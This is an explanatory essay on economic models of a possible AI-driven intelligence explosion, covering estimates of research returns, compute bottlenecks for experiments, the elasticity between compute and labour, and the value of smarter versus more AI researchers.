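Progress can be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. With an r of 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

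The threshold is also lower if the loop includes more than software. Erdil and colleagues describe an economy in which research input grows with the capital stock. Growth becomes explosive if r plus the elasticity of output with respect to capital exceeds 1, so if that elasticity is a third, r only has to exceed two-thirds.

### Harder ideas, high returns

The best-known evidence on returns to research comes from outside AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared growth with research effort across the US economy and in several industries. They estimated the "effective" number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. (The final version of their article appeared in 2020.)

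The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of 35 per cent a year. By the end of the period studied, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start to maintain that rate. The growth rate per researcher therefore fell by an average of 6.8 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues found declines of about 5 per cent a year for crop yields and similar declines for treatments for cancer and heart disease.

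This does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because the chip figures imply a high r. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, which takes some 42 years at 6.8 per cent a year. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period, so r was about 5. On these figures, research effort doubled every ten years and density every two, which fits Yudkowsky's remark about Intel. Forethought cites a similar estimate of about 5 for AI chips, measured by the price of computing, and about 7 for computing hardware over a longer period, though it warns that both may be too high. Better chips did not produce more chip engineers, so the high r did not lead to runaway growth.

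In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has been stable or slowing. Erdil and colleagues use data from 1948 to 2014 and divide productivity growth of 1.41 per cent a year by research growth of 5.15 per cent, which gives a return, r, of about 0.27. Ideas are getting harder to find both in the wider economy and in chips, but the return is nearly 20 times higher for chips.

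Part of that difference depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises output by a fixed percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Commenting on an earlier draft, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questioned whether exponential growth should be "our instinctive default". For AI research, a percentage gain in efficiency is a reasonable unit, because it lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers.

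### Estimates for software

The best data again come from chess. Stockfish's developers test changes to the program on a shared network of computers, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day as the research input. For output, they converted 255 measurements of the program's playing strength into savings in computing time. The best fit gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15), which is not statistically significantly below 1. Because the input was tests, r measures the return on experiments more than on programmers' thinking.

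The shortcut of dividing the growth rates, 55 per cent a year for efficiency by 23 per cent for tests, would have given 2.4, almost three times as high. It works best when both series have settled into steady growth. Before that, a program can improve quickly while effort barely grows, only because the hard part is still to come.

Erdil and colleagues had much less data for four other fields. For each, they had one average rate of improvement, and they estimated research input by counting how many people had written relevant papers in a database.

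| Field | Efficiency doubled every | r from dividing growth rates | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Boolean satisfiability, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

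The reinforcement learning row measures savings in training data instead of compute. Fast progress doesn't necessarily mean a high return. Efficiency improved about eight times as fast in computer vision as in linear programming, but simple division gives nearly the same r for both. The implied growth in the number of authors was almost 90 per cent a year in computer vision and about 7 per cent in linear programming.

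A single average rate can't determine λ, β and θ. Erdil and colleagues therefore started with a very wide range of possible values, which gave r a 90 per cent probability of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it with the one observation. The resulting range is much narrower, but it still depends partly on the starting range, and with so little data they could not check whether the equation fits.

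Forethought took the computer vision estimate as its main evidence and added a rough figure for algorithms in general. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the median algorithm family improved by 28 per cent a year on very large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of 4. But most programmers do not work on better algorithms, and Forethought puts little weight on this figure. It also guessed that improvements made after pretraining might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities might double it again. Its overall range for r was 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the stock of hardware stopped growing.

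### Two answers for language models

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who had worked on the previous study, returned to the question in 2025 with Parker Whitfill. They first repeated the method of counting publications, this time including language models, and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the 90 per cent intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. Language models had the highest central value and the only interval entirely above 1.

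Ho and Whitfill's second method used data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. It treats research input as a combination of people and compute:

r = g_A / (w × g_K + (1 − w) × g_L)

Here g_K is the growth rate of spending on compute, g_L is the growth rate of staff, and w is the weight on compute. If w is 0.67, one per cent more compute raises research input by 0.67 per cent. In competitive markets, w should equal compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute made up 59 per cent of the two combined. A broader calculation gave about 75 per cent, and Ho and Whitfill used the average of the two shares, 0.67.

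The estimated continuous growth rates are 1.1 a year for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, which means that each year they were multiplied by 3.0, 3.7 and 2.3 respectively. Research input therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

The weight on compute hardly matters here, because any value between 0.59 and 0.75 gives an r between 0.93 and 0.99. The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more. The next table keeps Ho and Whitfill's figures for research input and substitutes other estimates of the annual gain in efficiency:

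| Source of the efficiency estimate | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 0.64 |
| The 2024 study of language models | 2.7-fold | 0.86 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 3.0-fold | 0.96 |
| Redwood Research | 4.5-fold | 1.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.6 |

The first two estimates cover years up to 2023, so they fit OpenAI's data less well than the last two. The dividing line between rising and falling returns is an algorithmic gain of about 3.2-fold a year. Published estimates range well above and below that figure, so whether returns are rising or falling depends on which estimate is right.

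The publication and laboratory methods differ mainly in how fast they assume research input grew. If efficiency tripled each year, the publication method's r of 1.9 implies that input grew about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 3.2-fold at OpenAI. Some of the gap arises because the laboratory estimate counts compute as an input. Counting only staff would raise that estimate from 0.96 to 1.3, because gains from extra compute would be attributed to staff. An AI that could not obtain more compute could increase only the labour part of the input, so an r of 0.96 is too optimistic for a loop driven by software alone.

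### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate if the publication estimates were right. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central values for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Their paper is mainly about policy, and its contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The difference between the two is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times (log₂(10)/0.39). Chan and colleagues assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, roughly today's pace according to the Rosetta Stone study. Nine doublings, each taking 76 per cent as long as the last, would then take 17 months in total. By then, a year's worth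 of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation from the model assumes that r stays the same and that there are no other obstacles. Chan and colleagues discuss several possible obstacles, including shortages of data, tasks that AI cannot do, and training runs that last three months or more.

The time also depends on λ and β separately, which the data determine much less well than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce would immediately make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill themselves considered a λ above 1 unrealistic. A 2020 meta-analysis cited by Erdil and colleagues found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, which points to a value below 1. Repeating the calculation with the same r but lower values of λ gives:

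| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | About 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months | About 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 months | About 15 million-fold |

The last column matters because r cannot stay above 1 forever. Fixed hardware has physical limits, and r must fall to zero as software approaches them. Software might well have room for a 370-fold gain, but a 15 million-fold gain is much harder to be confident about.

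But progress might already be faster than it is today by the time AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The 17 months would shrink to less than four if the first doubling took one month, as in Forethought's example, and grow to 32 if it took 8.4 months, the rate in the 2024 study of language models.

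### What the estimates leave out

The measures of effort are weak. Language models use "residual connections", which let signals skip parts of a network and draw heavily on earlier work on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work, but adding all computer vision papers would include a lot of research that never helped language models. OpenAI's staff numbers also leave out the university research the company learned from. Ho and Whitfill thought including academic research would probably raise r, because academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than those of AI companies.

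Bloom and colleagues had the same problem with artificial light. Economists have good long-run data on its price, but the research that made it cheaper includes work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Bloom and colleagues could not construct a data series for all of this research, so they left the case out. Even where data exist, doubling the budget may not double the research, because wages rise and new recruits may be less productive than existing staff.

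Data for the US economy do not clearly show that the number of researchers, the usual measure of effort, affects productivity. The two rose together so closely (their correlation is 0.974) that 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, meaning that extra researchers had no effect. That is hard to believe, but the reasons for doubting it have to come from other evidence. They did find an effect for Stockfish, but warned that cause might run the other way, with people testing more when the program seemed to be improving.

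The output measures also have problems. For AI, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress, which would hide any acceleration from reasoning models. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly. If some algorithms work better only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, part of the measured return is due to hardware, and the estimate of r is too high. Leaving out improvements made after pretraining lowers the estimate.

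Another problem is that the AI estimates of r mostly use training efficiency, while the size of the AI workforce in the feedback loop depends on how much compute each model takes to run. Better training produces more capable AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that a given gain in training efficiency is worth the same percentage increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

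The most basic objection is to using the Jones equation at all. Economists developed and tested it on research that grew by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion might increase the research workforce by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so an infinite workforce would make infinite progress at once. Real researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits the progress that extra researchers can add, but it is harder to estimate.

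Forethought defends the equation as better than existing alternatives. It cites solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell by a regular percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, in some cases for decades. That supports the general shape of the curve, although production differs from research. Forethought still lists the equation among the assumptions most likely to undermine its conclusions.

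### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill concluded that further statistical work on the existing data would add little, and called for experiments. One would vary the data and the algorithms separately to measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of the progress comes from better data, they would consider an explosion less likely, though AI systems might also learn to produce better data. Another would assign researchers random compute budgets and compare what they discover. A third would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

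Random assignment would help establish cause and effect, which was a problem for the Stockfish estimate. It would not show how a workforce of millions of AI systems would behave, and only a few companies can afford tests at the largest scale. One reader doubted that the experiments were feasible and suggested studying the obstacles to automating actual research tasks, such as the amount of data a model needs to learn a new skill.

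AI companies could also publish more of what they already know. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining. They ask each company to report its rate of algorithmic progress and how it divides its research budget between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reporting compulsory.

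## Could a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the feedback?

The calculations with r assume that research grows in step with the number of AI researchers. But researchers also need experimental compute, the computing power they use to try out ideas rather than to train or serve a finished model. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers without giving it more chips. If every idea needs a test, most of a much larger workforce might be waiting for computing power.

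Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection before arguing against it. AI systems would probably design experiments better than people do, but once they had made experiments as efficient as possible, progress would slow down, because each new idea would take more experiments to find than the last.

### Substitutes and complements

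Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, like gas and electricity for heating a house. They are complements if neither is much use without the other, like lorries and drivers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per worker. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

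The standard formula for total research input, I, is:

I = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute and L is labour, both measured as multiples of today's amounts, and w is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w). Suppose that w is two-thirds and compute stays fixed while AI multiplies the labour:

| σ | Research input with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
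|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 16 times | 1,156 times | Unlimited |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 22 times | Unlimited |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.49 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

If σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers can raise research input by only half.

### Dividing the return by three

Ho and Whitfill applied the middle row to their estimates of r, using their compute weight of about two-thirds. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but research input rises by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 26 per cent. The effective return is therefore a third of r, and progress accelerates only if r is above 3.

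Their laboratory estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.32. Their publication estimates, which Chan and colleagues use for their tenfold acceleration, fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. Of the three 90 per cent intervals for those publication estimates, only the one for language models still reaches 1, at its upper end. Software efficiency would have to improve about 30-fold a year to raise the laboratory estimate to 3. Only MIRI's figure for matching earlier models, 16- to 60-fold, reaches that rate.

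Forethought's main report also set σ at 1, but it started from a higher range for r and halved it instead of dividing it by three, so part of the range stayed above 1. The weight of two-thirds on compute has some informal support. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, guessed that ten times more compute would make the programme about five times faster. If σ is 1, that implies a weight of 0.7.

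*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the condition is different for other values of σ. If σ is above 1, the threshold for r goes back to 1, because labour can eventually do nearly all the research. If σ is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have caused an intelligence explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

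### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 company-years of data from 2014 to 2024 on staff numbers, wages, training compute and the cost of renting chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If the two were strong complements, companies would have kept compute per employee roughly constant, but they increased it enormously. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

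They then measured the compute input instead as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. Suppose a company's largest training run and its research budget both grow tenfold. The company can run ten times as many experiments if useful ones can stay small, but no more than before if they have to grow with the largest run. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet companies did not replace them with more people. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labour are perfect complements.

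The two versions therefore give opposite answers about an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the result. That counts against the estimate of 2.58, but the estimate near zero also has a serious weakness. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

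The conclusion that compute and labour are substitutes is also less certain than it looks. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. An estimate below 1 implies that compute and labour are complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as giving qualitatively similar results.

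The method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips. One reader doubted this, guessing that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, even though it spends more on chips. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### How high is the ceiling?

Without a reliable figure for AI research, sceptics have borrowed one from other industries. An estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7. If AI research is similar, there is a limit to how far extra labour can speed it up, and the limit depends on the weight on compute as well as on σ. Forethought calculated it with equal weights on compute and labour. The last column substitutes Ho and Whitfill's weight:

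| σ | Maximum speed-up, compute weight of one half | Maximum speed-up, compute weight of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

Forethought found a speed-up limit below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited superhuman researchers could do so much to improve ideas and experiments. It concluded that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would not matter much until AI labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. But with the heavier weight on compute, a limit of 30 requires a σ of about 0.89. The argument also relies on a judgement about the maximum speed-up, which is close to what the formula was meant to determine.

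One reader raised a related problem by imagining a world with today's chips but only one, rather slow, AI researcher. Someone there who gave compute and research labour equal weights and used a σ of 0.83 would conclude that no number of superhuman AIs could work more than 32 times as fast as that one person. The equal weights would be wrong, because chips would be so plentiful that an extra one would add almost nothing. The present weight on compute therefore needs measuring as carefully as σ does.

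Forethought also questions whether estimates from manufacturing apply at all. These estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies have time to invent methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in this way within days or weeks.

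### How much compute goes into experiments?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. This combines a reported $3 billion for training with an estimated $2 billion for research, since nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes the two. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost only about $500 million.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, although OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times as large as either of the others. MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent without its video models.

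Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. The figures also measure spending rather than calculations, and chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Still, research compute at OpenAI seems to have been several times larger than the compute in its final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third as large. An error of the same size every year would not affect their estimates of σ, but nobody knows whether the ratio has been stable.

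Chip supply is growing quickly by most standards. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Leading developers are expanding faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. They can grow faster than the total supply for a while because most AI compute probably goes to other users.

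If the number of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take five years to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues think that once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold in months or years. If experiments and labour were strict complements, the number of chips would then limit the pace of progress. If experimental compute grew 2.5-fold a year, Ho and Whitfill's r of 0.96 implies that software would become about 2.4 times as efficient each year, compared with about 3 times recently. A shortage of compute would therefore prevent an explosion but would not stop progress.

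### Getting more from each chip

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for each experiment, but the objection is based on a fixed amount of experimental compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the formula, doubling both quantities doubles research input for any value of σ. The threefold reduction therefore disappears, and the threshold for r is 1 again.

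Efficiency gains help only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. They don't help if researchers have to test their ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, because companies use the same gains to make the largest models better. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The number of possible near-frontier experiments has therefore fallen, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against strict complementarity but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

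Many past discoveries did not need much compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But this tally gives small refinements the same weight as major advances, and the compute needed for the innovations that used significant resources doubled every year. Small tests can also miss ideas that are valuable mainly at large scale, as suggested by the transformer's advantage over older designs, which grows with scale.

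In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers expected experimental compute to be a bottleneck, but thought that abundant AI labour could get significantly more out of it by designing and prioritising experiments better, or by concentrating on improvements that need no large experiments. Their guesses for the overall pace of progress ranged from 2 to 20 times today's pace.

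*TasteVal* (2026) provides some experimental evidence. It gave the model Opus 5.0 research tasks at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model had to keep thinking after starting an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Compute efficiency rose with the amount of thinking across the four settings. The fourth setting was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the highest ordinary setting, but it cost 53 per cent more, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. Thinking may replace some experiments, but this result is weak evidence of what would happen with a hundred times as much thinking.

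### Direct tests

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ instead of inferring it from prices. The trial that Ho and Whitfill proposed would vary only researchers' compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well, but warn that this would be expensive. AI agents could replace the human teams at lower cost. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a suitable environment, in which an AI agent spends a fixed budget on generating data, training models and evaluating them. Researchers can change the budget and see how the results respond. To estimate σ, they would also have to vary the amount of AI labour separately.

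The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help to measure the weight on compute but would be little help in measuring σ. If that weight is two-thirds, doubling only the researchers raises research input by 30 per cent when σ is 2, by 26 per cent when it is 1 and by 20 per cent when it is 0.5. Few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. Asking about a hundred times as many researchers would separate the three cases easily, but no manager has experience of that.

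Ho and Whitfill's proposed scaling tests would address whether experiments must grow with the largest models, the issue on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. Experiments need not grow with the models if most improvements found in small training runs still work in much larger ones.

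## Are smarter researchers worth more than additional ones?

When computing power for experiments is scarce, one researcher who chooses the right experiments may achieve more than a hundred who choose badly. Yudkowsky wanted to compare the value of smarter researchers with that of a thousand times as much computing power, but he didn't expect to find good data for the comparison. He said more about two other ways of adding thought, which were making it faster and spreading it over more minds.

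### Faster minds and more minds

Some discoveries have to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody else had discovered electricity and passed the knowledge on. Intel was spending about 17 per cent of its sales on research and development, so it could have doubled its researchers, at some cost, to try to get new chips twice as fast. It did not, and Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its best future discoveries to build on ones it had not yet made.

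Faster thinking helps with problems of this kind, and human brains are slow. A neuron fires about 100 times a second, so a brain can carry out at most about 100 steps in sequence each second, even though billions of neurons work in parallel. A 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ steps in sequence in a day. A conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain only about 10¹² remarks.

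Thinking twice as fast would help astronomers little, because they would still have to wait for telescopes. However, Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that brains limit their work more than instruments do. This is weaker evidence about AI research, where experiments can keep running while the researchers sleep.

Yudkowsky's main example of adding minds is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence substantially.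 Many of the voters were also too weak to contribute much, so the game provides little evidence of what 5,000 copies of a strong player could do.

Adding researchers also helps little if discoveries have to come in sequence, and copies of an AI would face the same limit. But Yudkowsky thinks science gains so little from extra scientists mainly because of human failings. Scientists may cling to old theories until they retire, or an organisation may have room for only one to five "heroes", which discourages everyone else from attempting anything important. People also have to explain their ideas in speech and spend years learning what others already know, whereas a computer can copy a skill directly. He admits that this kind of sociology is not really his field.

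Because of these failings, he still suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to the relevant problems. Counting every synapse of seven billion people gives about 10²⁶ operations a second, which he discounts for sleep, schooling, bureaucracy and the fact that most people aren't scientists. He puts no numbers on the individual losses, so his conclusion is a hunch.

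### Why models count copies

Most later modellers avoided the question of intelligence. In the Jones equation, research input is a single number, and better software raises it only by allowing more copies of the same AI to run. Researchers can at least estimate software efficiency, but nobody knows how to convert intelligence into an amount of research.

The equation's drawback is that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world, yet the equation implies they would make infinite progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that, under the same equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

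Ho and Whitfill could not tell which way this biases estimates of r, the return to research effort. Intelligence might be so valuable in research that r is higher than estimated. But if output were also measured as intelligence, it would probably have grown more slowly than effective compute, and r would be lower.

Large differences in researchers' pay could reflect small differences in skill. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoc to over $30 million for a superstar. OpenAI used $5 billion of research and development compute in 2024, so someone who made it 1 per cent more productive would have been worth $50 million.

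### How many copies is a better model worth?

As in the Hex experiments, a model can make up for less training by using more compute to answer. The exchange rate between training compute and answering compute gives a rough idea of how much quantity it takes to replace quality.

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated the trade-off between compute for training and compute for answering from five techniques, such as letting a model write out its reasoning and choosing the best of many attempts. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about a factor of ten in one kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more of the other. Cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 10 to 100 times as much compute for answering, according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute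 Thresholds*. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times more compute for answering is often equivalent to 3 to 10 times more pretraining.

MIRI checked the rule on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70 per cent, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many. If the model was also smaller, each token took less compute, so total inference compute rose less than 14-fold.

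According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, running a model more can make up for less training compute only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest range on tasks where a computer can check the answer with little computation. On those tasks, a millionfold increase in attempts could make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues use the exchange rate to put quality and quantity into one formula:

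effective AI labour = K × C^γ

K is the compute for running AI researchers and C is their capability, defined as e^ECI. Multiplying training compute by 10 multiplies C by about 10^6.5. If that increase in C is worth as much as multiplying K by 10 to 100, γ lies between 1/6.5 and 2/6.5, which is roughly their range of 0.15 to 0.3.

Raising a model's score by one ECI point is then worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, so one copy of the newer model would be worth about 11 to 120 copies of the older one. Using a thousand times as much compute to run more copies would be worth as much as raising the score by 23 to 46 points.

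That is the closest anyone has come to putting a number on Yudkowsky's question, but it is a weak estimate. The exchange rate comes from 2023 models answering test questions, whereas research can take months. A thousandfold increase is also near or beyond the limit of where the trade usually works. The formula has no such limit, so it implies that enough copies of GPT-2 could do any amount of research.

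In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress sustains its own acceleration only if each ECI point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. This requires companies to spend about half their research budgets on running AI researchers if γ is 0.3, and their entire research budgets if γ is 0.15. There are almost no public data on the share they actually spend.

### Research taste

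Research taste is the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. Researchers with better taste learn more from each experiment, so better taste could speed up research even when experimental compute is fixed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats research taste as the most likely driver of a software intelligence explosion, and as a more natural measure than the number of parallel workers.

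In the model, a "taste-only singularity" would occur if, once AI does all the research, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. Whether this is possible depends on how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's, how quickly AI taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

With the forecasters' median values, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, so taste alone is not enough to make the doublings speed up. They do speed up in 38 per cent of the forecasters' simulations. In 17 per cent of the simulations, each doubling takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the last, so the whole series would take little more than three times as long as the first doubling.

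These results depend heavily on guesswork. The forecasters had no long record of AI taste, so they estimated its growth from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. They also assumed that the value of taste grows exponentially, so that if three standard deviations make a researcher's experiments 3.7 times as valuable, nine make them about 50 times as valuable. A survey of 12 people roughly fits this pattern within the human range, but one reader reasonably asked whether it holds for a researcher nine standard deviations above the median.

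Direct tests of AI models' research taste have given mixed results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, while other researchers agreed on an estimated 77 per cent. Most models scored close to chance, and the margin of error was about 10 points either way.

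The researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77 per cent by keeping only judgements that people felt strongly about after discussion, and pairs with a large difference in score. The test measures agreement with people, so a model with better taste than the judges would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

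The LessWrong post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* avoids this problem by testing whether models can predict which papers will gain citations fastest, and reaches the conclusion in its title. But citations partly measure popularity, as they did in Hanson's test of whether AI progress is lumpy.

Anthropic's own comparison was more favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. A model could plausibly decide well what to do next within a project and still judge poorly which project to start.

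### Cheaper AI and more able AI

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI divides AI research into many tasks. He defines capability as the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work each unit of compute does on them. He holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed.

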